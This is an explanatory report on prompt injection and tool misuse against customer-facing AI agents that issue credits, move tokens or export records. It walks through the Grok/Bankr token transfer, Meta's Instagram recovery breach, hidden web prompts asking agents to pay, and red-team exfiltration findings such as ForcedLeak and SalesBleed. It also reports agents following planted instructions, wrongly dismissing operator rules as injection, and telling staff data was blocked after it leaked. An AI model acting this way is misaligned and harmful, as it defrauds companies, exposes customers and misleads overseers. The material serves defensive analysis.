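# Prompt injection and tool misuse in customer-facing AI agents that can pay, credit or export data

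## How customer-facing agents come to move money and release records

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that converses with a company's customers and can use software functions to act for them or for the company. Earlier support chatbots mostly gave scripted answers. They passed requests to move money or change account data to an employee, who decided whether to allow them. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies now connect language models directly to the systems that issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords, so the model makes much of the decision that the employee used to make. The model bases its decisions on text, some of which comes from people who want money or data they have no right to. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Live services have already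 suffered losses through their agents, though not all of these were caused by prompt injection.

### From message to executed call

Suppose an online retailer of household goods has an agent with three functions: looking up an order, issuing store credit, and exporting a customer's order history by email. To use one, the agent's model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, such as a credit of a given amount on a given order. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." The retailer's code takes the function name and arguments from the model's response, runs the function, and sends the result back along with the conversation so far. The model then outputs another call or its answer. It receives a description of what each function does and the result of each call, but never the function's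 code.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and gives refunds for lost orders as an example of an action a developer might connect to it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent by this loop, as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function) and feeds the result into the next prompt.

Suppose that a customer, Ines, has logged in and wants some money back on a lamp.

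1. Ines writes that the $64 lamp from her last order arrived with a chipped shade, and that she will keep it in return for a partial credit.
2. The retailer's code assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the descriptions of the three functions and Ines's message, and sends it to the model.
3. The model responds with a tool call to look up the order. Code runs the lookup and returns the record: the lamp, its price, the delivery date, and a note that someone typed for the courier.
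4. The company's instructions allow a credit of up to a fifth of the price when a customer keeps a damaged item. The model proposes a second call, for a credit of $12.80 on that order.
5. Code runs the credit function, which adds $12.80 to Ines's balance and returns a confirmation.
6. The model tells Ines that the credit is on her account.

Defences in this sequence can be language filters or checks in the tool layer. A language filter judges text. It may be a classifier that reads Ines's message before step 2, the order record returned in step 3, or the reply in step 6. The term also covers an instruction in the prompt and the model's own trained refusal. The tool layer is the ordinary code between the model and the functions, and a check there would run between steps 4 and 5 (and before the lookup in step 3). It would compare the proposed call with the company's records, so the result wouldn't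 depend on how Ines phrased her message. It would check whether the order belongs to the logged-in account, whether the retailer has already given a credit for it, and whether $12.80 is no more than a fifth of $64.

The rule limiting the credit to a fifth of the price could go in the prompt or in the tool's code. In the prompt, it is a language filter that the model may misapply or drop under pressure. A comparison in code caps the credit whatever the conversation contained, which is why checks in the tool layer can bound a loss. Neither version establishes whether the lampshade is chipped, so a customer who lies about the damage and asks for no more than the permitted amount passes both.

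The steps roughly follow the rules that *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how AI judges grade the work of agents, sets for an online retailer's refund agent. That agent must verify the customer, look up the order before judging it, read the policy for the item, confirm eligibility before moving money, and refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate. Another rule requires each call's arguments to come from the goal or an earlier observation. This keeps the agent from making up an order number, but not from using arguments taken from the courier note in Ines's order, which counts as an earlier observation regardless of who wrote it.

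What the model writes to a customer can also differ from what the company's systems do. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) asks a support agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. The correct reply does not confirm a credit. In the retailer's case, a false promise in step 6 moves no money by itself, and a polite, unremarkable reply is not evidence that step 5 went as it should have.

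### Which actions a company can take back

Three types of function matter most here. A wallet function transfers money or digital tokens. A credit function issues refunds, store credit or vouchers, waives fees, or changes a credit limit. An export function sends stored records out of the system by file, message, email or link. The retailer has a credit function and an export function but no wallet function. Its order lookup changes nothing, but it brings data into the conversation, where the model can repeat it.

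Store credit is the easiest of these to undo because it is an entry in the retailer's own ledger, and the retailer can cancel it until the customer spends it. After that, the retailer has lost goods and must pursue the customer for them like any other creditor. A card refund is harder to reverse than unspent credit because the money is now at someone else's bank.

Whether a payment made through a wallet function can be reversed depends largely on whether an intermediary has the power to reverse it. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer if it acts before the recipient withdraws the money. A transfer on a public blockchain usually has no such intermediary, although some token issuers can freeze a balance, so the sender depends on the recipient to send the tokens back. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls legal protections "murky" when a customer has handed a purchase to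 an AI agent and it goes wrong.

The company cannot recall a record once it has been released. It may persuade the recipient to delete the file, but it cannot find out how many copies exist. It also cannot replace the leaked information the way a bank replaces a stolen card number, because Ines's address and purchase history remain accurate after the leak.

A retailer that reviews its store credits every evening will catch many bad ones before anybody spends them. Reviewing exports on the same schedule would be too late to stop the data from leaving, and would only help the retailer work out whom to notify.

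### Instructions and data in one stream

Direct injection is prompt injection typed by the person talking to the agent. Indirect injection is prompt injection placed in data that the agent reads, such as a web page, a form entry or a payment description. NIST distinguishes the two by who the attacker is. The system's primary user carries out a direct attack, while an indirect attack comes from a third party with control over some resource that the model will take in, and often harms the primary user. A bank transfer's description is one such resource. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) point out in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the sender writes the description, so when a customer asks an assistant about recent transactions, a stranger's words enter the prompt. The courier note at the retailer is the same kind of resource.

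Sources define "prompt injection" differently, which affects how one reads their reports. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when a third party misleads the model, which excludes a customer who types the attack. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines it more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP counts any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if it comes from a legitimate user.

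An injection that reaches a tool call can change which tool the agent selects or which arguments it passes. FINOS's *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, part of a risk framework for financial firms, distinguishes the two: an agent that should check a balance may select a transfer function instead, or it may select the correct payment function but pass the wrong account number or amount. A list of permitted functions restricts the choice of tool but does little to prevent wrong arguments.

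This works because everything in steps 2 and 3 of Ines's request reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI, function descriptions go into the system message along with the operator's instructions. In Anthropic's format, function results return inside a user message. Labels mark off these parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are also input, and nothing beyond that training makes the model follow them.

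David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type fragments of it into web forms and have the database run them. Parameterised queries ended that by passing the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. He argues that language models cannot make this separation, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

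Experiments on models' internals support the diagnosis. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input) whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) cites earlier tests by Zverev and colleagues in which no model reliably separated the two, and neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning was enough to solve the problem. *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions, which improved separation scores across several families of open models. The lack of a mark therefore comes from how developers currently build models, and they could change it, although the improved scores don't amount to the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

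Training does help. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI states that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product, but there is no reason to doubt the general direction. Still, refusal is not certain in any individual case, and a model can also reject legitimate instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) prints the transcript of a support agent whose role instructions required it to make a retention offer before honouring a refund. The agent mistook these instructions for a prompt injection, said it would ignore them, and went ahead with the refund request. It could refund only $500 directly, so it escalated the $899 charge to billing. One transcript proves little about how often this happens, but it shows a model wrongly inferring the origin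 of text from its tone.

### The confused deputy

A model that follows a stranger's instructions is mainly dangerous when it has more power than the stranger. The retailer's agent does, because it must serve every customer. It connects to the order database through a service account (an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person) that can read and credit every customer's orders. Ines has a right only to her own order history, but the agent can fetch anyone's. If someone induces it to request another customer's history, the database receives a valid request from an account with full permission to make it.

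Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that someone else lacks, and that person leads it to use the authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler was allowed to write to its own directory so that it could keep a statistics file there. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether it was using the user's authority or its own.

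Hardy adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its licence. Something similar can happen at the retailer. An order lookup that accepts any order number is reasonable when trained staff use it, but it becomes a way into every customer's records when strangers can reach it through an agent. Willing describes developers who give a model broad access to customer and billing systems when a narrow permission would do, so an agent that only needs to read a balance can also edit it. Logs may then record only that the "System" acted, which gives investigators little information.

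Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over a single token that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, and to have the compiler use only that token. David C accepts that a classical confused deputy can be cured but denies that a language model can, calling it "inherently confusable". The two positions are compatible, because a company can reduce the authority available to the model even if the model stays confusable. To lighten the model's work, OpenAI recommends that when the application already knows the order number, developers leave it out of the function's arguments and have code supply it. This also limits the model's authority, since text cannot alter an argument that the model does not fill in. An export function that takes no address, and always sends to the one on file for the logged-in customer, gives an attacker much less to exploit.

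### Three failures under one name

Prompt injection and at least two other failures can lead an agent to wrongly pay out money or release a record. People tend to attribute such incidents to prompt injection, but the other failures need different fixes.

In prompt injection proper, the model follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A customer can also persuade the agent without changing its instructions, by pleading or lying until the policy appears to allow what it forbids. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational threats to agents with tools, includes a caller who wants a $129.99 return paid as a new store credit, mailed to an address she supplies. The policy permits such a credit only if the account's profile lists a matching authorisation, which an offline process writes. Her profile lists none, and she invents a prior approval. The agent should issue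 an ordinary refund to the gift card already on the account. A classifier that looks for injected commands would miss her lie because it contains no command, but a credit function that checked the profile for an authorisation would reject the call.

In the third failure, the function never checks who is asking, so an attacker does not need to deceive the model. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes chatbots that email customers a transcript of their conversation, and reports a researcher's finding that some of these features do not properly verify the requester. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research group, built an investment assistant to study such weaknesses and included a tool that returned other users' data because it had no authorisation check. Unit 42 lists prompt injection among the threats in all nine scenarios it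 tested, but this scenario is the only one for which it does not recommend content filtering. It recommends testing the tool for vulnerabilities instead.

The boundaries are not always sharp. Another task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* has an agent summarise a support ticket in which the customer claims, in a comment, that a staff member already agreed to a full refund and a discount. The comment reaches the model through data, as an indirect injection would, but it contains no instruction, only a false claim that the agent may mistake for a record. OpenAI thinks the distinction matters less than it used to, because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. It compares the agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead that worker sometimes,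 and uses other systems to cap the amounts.

This is sound for someone designing a refund limit, because the limit works the same way whatever misled the agent, but the distinction still matters to someone reading incident reports. OWASP's list of risks for AI agents has separate entries for goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. OWASP also ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, while conceding that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine reports OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to stop injection, so few clear cases become public. Some of the gap may also come from how incidents are classified. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for an application with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose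 from sixth place to third in the same list. If an agent follows a planted instruction and issues a credit it should never have been able to issue, the incident could reasonably go under either heading.

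## Incidents in live services

Two incidents from spring 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to identify, at least roughly, which kind of failure caused each. In May, a stranger got one AI system to write a payment instruction that a second system carried out, moving tokens worth about $150,000 to $200,000. From April to the end of May, people used an AI support tool at Meta to take over Instagram accounts. Meta attributes the takeovers to a missing check in ordinary code.

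### The Grok and Bankr transfer

Bankr lets customers trade and send digital tokens by writing ordinary sentences to a bot, sometimes in public posts on the social network X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own X account and replies publicly there. According to a Bankr developer who goes by 0xDeployer, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

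On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger's address on Base, a public blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the incident from posts on X and the blockchain record. Somebody posted an encoded message, in Morse code by most accounts. In a public reply, Grok translated it into a plain English transfer instruction addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

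In this reconstruction, Grok never called a wallet function. It wrote a sentence, and Bankr's bot had the wallet function. The bot correctly identified the account that posted the command, but could not tell from that who had composed it. This is a confused deputy problem involving two companies. Grok's account had the authority to spend, and a stranger used that authority by getting Grok to repeat some words. A language filter at Bankr would have had little to detect, because by then the text was an ordinary transfer request like those Bankr's customers write.

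Grok's wallet had also gained new transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave it a Bankr Club Membership token, which activated the full set of transfer functions. CryptoSlate agrees that the membership widened the wallet's transfer rights, but reports only that the attacker had identified the token there beforehand, and treats it as one part of the explanation. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could widen the wallet's permissions by sending it a token, whereas in Hardy's story somebody at the company gave the compiler its licence.

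Bankr had foreseen this kind of attack. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of its agent had a hardcoded rule to ignore replies from Grok, so that Grok's text could not inject instructions into the agent. Bankr's developers then rewrote the agent and did not carry the rule over. The company has since installed a stricter block on Grok's account. The missing safeguard was ordinary code, so the loss reflects how Bankr managed changes to its software as much as it reflects the weaknesses of language models.

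CryptoSlate describes several other controls as already available to account owners, including restricted access keys and a switch that stops the bot from acting on X replies, while BeInCrypto says Bankr introduced them in response. Even if the controls existed on 4 May, they were optional, and the wallet had no administrator to turn them on. Bankr says it does not hold the wallet or its keys, but BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. However the keys were held, Bankr's software was the last place where code could have blocked the payment.

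Estimates of the loss vary with the price each source used. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000, but also puts the value at the time of the transfer near $174,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. The recipient quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. All of these estimates are market values, and the sale may have brought in less because selling 3 billion tokens can push down the price.

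0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At the reported values, the remaining 20% is worth $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal bug bounty, a payment for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejects that description and calls the transfer theft. It says the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If so, most of the money came back because people could identify the recipient and put pressure on him, which they could not have done if he had hidden his identity better.

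The transfer is much better documented than its cause. Anyone can look up the payment on the blockchain, but the attacker deleted the original post and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its description of the message comes from other people's posts. BeInCrypto refers to a "crafted reply" and mentions Morse code only as a technique that researchers have flagged in similar attacks. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankr's bot, but the entry qualifies almost every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly" and cites two articles. The sources agree on the order of events, but the exact wording of the message is too uncertain to support conclusions such as whether a particular classifier would have caught it.

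### Account recovery at Meta

Meta introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025 and extended it to all accounts in March 2026, with the ability to reset passwords. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, concerns High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that people locked out of their Instagram accounts can ask to email them a password reset link. The tool sent some links to addresses that had never belonged to the account, and the recipients could then set a new password.

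According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported a breach that affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May.

Most press accounts describe Meta's AI chatbot as following hackers' instructions. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, reports hackers' claims that they asked the assistant to change the email address on a target's account. Krebs on Security (2026) describes instructions for how to "trick" the bot. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* adds that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity first.

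Meta instead blames a bug in a separate code path. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," the company says in the letter. According to Meta, the system should have rejected requests where the address given did not match the one on the account, but the bug meant that it did not check. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone also told the New York Times that back-end checks failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*).

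These accounts can be reconciled, because the reporters had videos of the conversations, while Meta was describing the code that ran afterwards. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) gives both versions, saying that the bug "tricked" the chatbot and then quoting Meta on the separate code path. If Meta is right, the model passed along an address it had received in conversation, and the tool layer failed to refuse it. This would be an example of the third failure described earlier, in which a function never checks who is asking. Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, thinks the incident hardly qualifies as injection, and that the error was to connect a support bot to a function that could hand over an account in a single step.

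Meta has an interest in clearing its agent of blame, because in early June it was launching a "business agent" that other companies can use to book appointments and complete transactions with their customers. But its planned fix is consistent with its explanation, since it promises to repair the address check before it relaunches the tool. Meta's account differs somewhat from that of Krebs on Security, which describes a video in which the assistant links a new address to the account and sends it a one-time code. Meta describes a reset link going to an address not connected to the account. These may be two descriptions of one process, or there may have been more than one way in.

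The phrase "functioned as intended" also leaves Meta's design open to question, because the tool was meant to accept a destination address from the person making the request. If code had always supplied the address on file, there would have been no need to check the requester's address against it. But some people are locked out because they have lost their old email address, and a blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost address among the assistant's jobs. Meta says that the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts rose by 30% last year because of its automated support agents. A company that refused every new address would turn away users who had lost their old one, so it needs another way for them to prove ownership. The assistant seems to have given some weight to the requester's location, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot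 made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), but location is weak evidence of identity.

### How many accounts, and when

The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound. Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond the password, such as a one-time code), and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. SecurityWeek points out that the rightful owners may have made some of those logins.

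Internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw give a larger total of roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Of these, 20,000 were breached, and more than 3,500 had their usernames taken over and changed. The two totals probably measure different things. In the other 14,000 or so cases, an attacker may have triggered a reset but never got in, although the newspaper does not explain the difference. The username changes are the clearest sign of hostile takeover, since an owner recovering an account has little reason to rename it. On these figures, attackers took over at least 3,500 accounts and at most about 20,000.

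The dates are also less certain than the official entry suggests. Engadget cites 404 Media's report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, weeks before Meta's starting date. Meta's letter says that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks. Yet The Next Web, relaying TechCrunch, reports that more users lost access on 2 June and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some of the users who reported losing access may have noticed late. The internal documents record a decision to leave all products running and pause one experiment, a password-recovery chat. That would be consistent with the letter if the paused experiment was the vulnerable tool, but the quoted passages do not show whether it was.

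Several outlets list the dormant Obama White House account as the best-known account taken over through the assistant. Meta confirmed to reporters that somebody had hacked the account but disputed that they had used the assistant to do it.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Early reports conflict on whether accounts with two-factor authentication were safe. MacRumors (2026) wrote on 1 June that the assistant appeared to have bypassed two-factor authentication in some cases. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* states that the attack bypassed it entirely, and CPO Magazine reports a similar claim from some of the victims.

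Meta's letter, however, says that a person who had reset a password could log in only if the account holder had not enabled two-factor authentication. The attackers who released the video also said that their method failed against every account with a second factor, according to Krebs on Security. They were advertising the method and had no obvious reason to invent a limit on it. On 10 June Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had sent password resets to protected accounts but had not compromised them.

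That correction suggests how the confusion arose. The tool would start a password reset without asking for the second factor, which a witness could fairly call a bypass, but Instagram still required the second factor at login. On balance, the evidence favours Meta's account. Meta's count of 20,225 victims does not help settle the question, because it includes only users without two-factor authentication and would leave out anyone whose protected account was taken over.

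### Why a password reset belongs with refunds and exports

High Touch Support could not make payments, but it could change who controlled an account, and most checks on payments depend on that. A stranger who gets Ines's login from a support agent can pass the retailer's ownership check on her orders. Sending exported files only to the address on record adds no protection once the stranger can change that address. If a company carefully limits its refund function but lets an agent reset passwords on weak evidence, an attacker can use a password reset to get around those limits.

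The breach also exposed data on the scale of a large export. Anyone who got into an account could read its direct messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, Meta warned that intruders may also have had access to connected Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta returned control of the accounts by cancelling outstanding reset links and making affected users verify themselves again, but it could not establish what the intruders had read or copied.

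Short Instagram usernames also sell on a grey market, and the Telegram account that published the video linked to claims that the hijacked names had a resale value of more than half a million dollars. That estimate comes from the sellers and may be inflated. Still, the resale value explains why people used the tool on thousands of accounts even though it had no wallet or credit function.

### Websites aimed at agents that pay

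In the Bankr and Meta cases, the attacker wrote to a particular service. Zscaler, a security company, has found attackers who instead publish web pages and wait for agents to read them. Mascellino (2026) reported the findings on 6 July in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The findings concern any agent that can both browse and pay, including one that shops for a customer.

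Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posing as software documentation contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, that presented a payment of about $3 as a routine step in fixing an error. The site also showed payment options to human developers, so agents were not its only targets. Zscaler connected it to ten code repositories that linked to similar sites, and SC Media reports that those sites asked for small payments on other pretexts, such as settling a copyright dispute. In the second campaign, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to try to make AI systems recommend it as the real site. It did not ask for payment.

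These findings show that somebody is writing pages to extract money from agents, but not that any agent has paid. Zscaler found that the cryptocurrency address on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear on a public ledger.

Zscaler observed payments only in its own laboratory. It built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with no real money. It tested the agent with 26 language models, and four made the payment (two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models). To test the site imitating DeBank, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked each model which addresses it trusted. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was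 available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test setup and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Zscaler writes that these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong a claim for a sandbox test. Four out of 26 is a share of models, not of attempts, so it is not an attack success rate, and it doesn't show how many agents in use run on those four models. Zscaler removed spending limits to find the largest possible exposure. That was a reasonable way to test the models, but the result is weak evidence about agents whose operators have set a limit. Zscaler also sells a product that detects such pages. Still, the test shows that the pages can work on some widely available models, so the lack of a confirmed victim is a poor reason to ignore them.

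Later summaries did not clearly distinguish attempts from losses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are labelled as machine-written. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses and classifies them as harm that has already happened. The Zscaler post on which the entry is based documents no such losses.

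### What incident reports can and cannot establish

Incidents are good evidence that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. The Bankr transfer, for example, showed that public text can reach a wallet function in a working service. Incidents also provide figures for the damage, which a laboratory can only estimate, and reveal causes that a test of the model alone would miss. Testing only Grok or only Bankr's current code would not have revealed that a rewrite had removed a safeguard.

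The known incidents are a poor guide to frequency. Meta disclosed how many accounts intruders may have entered, but calculating a rate would also require the number of recovery requests the tool handled or the number of failed attempts. The known cases are also not a fair sample. The Bankr transfer came to light because both the posts and the ledger were public. Meta had to notify state authorities because personal data was at risk, and by then intruders had defaced prominent accounts. A retailer whose agent grants a few hundred unjustified store credits usually has no comparable duty to report it, and may record the loss as ordinary refund abuse. Leaks and thefts that outsiders can see will therefore be over-represented relative to unjustified credits.

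Counting entries in incident databases does not solve this. The Bankr loss appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, so anyone merging the two catalogues must remove the duplicate. The OECD monitor also gives the Zscaler campaigns the same status as the Bankr theft, though only the theft has a known loss. Databases are just as likely to omit incidents. In its notice to users, Meta attributed the breach to "a bug in our account recovery system" and did not mention AI, so a researcher with only that notice would have no reason to file it as an AI incident. If researchers report a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, these counts either exclude it or include it as a hazard.

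Incident reports give even weaker evidence about which defence would have worked. CryptoSlate lists controls that it says would have changed the outcome at Bankr, including approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation. The list is sensible, but nobody has replayed the attack with each control in place, and CryptoSlate concedes that the effect of a spending limit depends on where the owner sets it. Restoring the block on Grok's replies closes the path this attacker took, but leaves open whether text from another account could reach the wallet function.

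The inference is firmer for Meta, because a check that refused unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the system from sending those reset links. Even so, we cannot tell from the incident what the attackers would have tried next, or whether the assistant would have resisted a more convincing story.

Among the controls in these incidents, two-factor authentication comes closest to having been tested, because the same attack reached accounts with and without it. If Meta and the attackers are right, it stopped takeovers even after the support tool had let the attacker reset the password. This comparison arose by accident, because some users had switched it on and others had not. The incidents offer no such comparison for refund limits or approved-recipient lists. Getting one would require running the same attack against the same agent with the control on and then off.

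## Security tests of support and banking assistants

Since 2025 several security firms have attacked support, sales and banking assistants and published what they extracted. Unlike incident investigators, they know exactly what the agent was sent and can usually see what it did in response. Some found flaws in products that companies were already using, one built a replica of somebody else's agent, and others built their own agent to attack. Results from live products carry more weight, because a researcher who builds the agent also decides which checks it lacks.

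### A replica that emailed out customer records

In 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built and attacked a replica of a customer-service agent made by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey had built the original in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code, and Microsoft had featured it in a video to show what the tool could do. The original agent received customers' emails, filled in missing details from company databases and forwarded each request to the right employee.

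Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the replica as slimmed down. It had a reference file of about ten rows and a connection to Salesforce, the customer relationship management (CRM) software that many companies use to keep records of customers, enquiries and sales. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, adds that the connection led to a Salesforce test system, so no real customer's data was exposed.

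The replica accepted email from any address. Zenity's researchers first got it to disclose the names of its files and tools. Further emails made it send them the whole reference file and then dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted into one message. No employee saw or approved anything. The agent fetched the records with its Salesforce lookup and sent them by email, and it needed both functions for its normal work. A support agent has to be able to email new customers, so a short list of approved recipients would have made it useless. It had no check that the records in an email related to the recipient.

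Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's testing suggests that it was mainly a classifier that blocks injected text before it reaches the agent. If so, Microsoft left the lookup and email functions unchanged. Zenity expects other wordings to get past the classifier.

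### ForcedLeak and the list of approved destinations

Noma Security's "ForcedLeak" finding concerned Agentforce, Salesforce's commercial platform for building agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce together with a common type of public web form. Prospective customers use these forms to send a company their details and a short description of what they want. Anyone can submit one without logging in, and the text goes straight into the company's CRM.

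Noma planted instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked the agent to process new enquiries, it followed the planted instructions as well as the employee's request. It looked up other people's enquiries and put their data into the web address of an image. A browser that loads an image sends the address to the server hosting it, so whoever controlled that server received the data. ForcedLeak is a borderline example of an attack on a customer-facing agent, because the person using the agent was an employee. But the planted text came from outside, and an agent that answers customers from the same records would read it too.

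Salesforce limited its pages to contacting a list of approved domains. One domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma called the result "a trusted exfiltration channel", according to the trade publication Salesforce Ben. The software checked the address against the list correctly, but Salesforce had not removed the domain after it expired.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Salesforce described the list as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", thereby acknowledging that some injections will succeed.

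According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the Salesforce web app enforces the restriction by replacing every address that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder before it displays an agent's reply. The browser then can't load the address, and the customer can't click it. This works without detecting whether a text is hostile. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned at the time that legitimate links, such as one to a feedback form, would stop working unless administrators added each outside site to the list. Each added domain may also expire later.

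PromptArmor notes that removing addresses from displayed replies does not stop an agent from sending data by calling a function, and recommends other defences for that case, such as human approval. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) reported that researchers had used a public enquiry form to make Salesforce's Agentforce return CRM data by email. The article also describes a similar flaw in Microsoft Copilot, where a form entry could make the assistant email customer data to an attacker. Both companies patched their products.

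*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity then bypassed the restriction itself. Zenity named the finding SalesBleed and published it on 24 September 2026. The attack again entered through the public enquiry form. This time the list was sound, but the code that checked addresses against it mishandled some and let them through. Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, and the agent could have fetched anything else its query tool could reach.

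A fuller Russian account, Antipov (2026), *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the browser had already sent the data. Anyone relying on the agent's own report could therefore miss the leak. The planted record also stayed in the CRM, so each later question about it could trigger the instructions again. In a related attack, the agent posted messages in a company's Slack workspace without asking anyone to confirm them and without making clear who had started them. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages to staff under a trusted name.

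Salesforce received the report in June and fixed the address check in August. It now requires confirmation by default before an agent takes risky actions in Slack. Its restriction on destinations has failed twice in about a year, first through a stale entry and then through a faulty comparison. Both were ordinary software defects that programmers know how to find and repair, whereas a classifier has to recognise wordings that nobody has written yet.

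### Free trips and other people's card numbers

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by Tenable, another security company, describes an AI travel agent that Tenable built in Copilot Studio as a test target. The agent could create, read and edit reservations, and it was connected to a file of invented customers and card details. Its prompt contained restrictive instructions. The researchers attacked it by typing in the chat, as a customer would.

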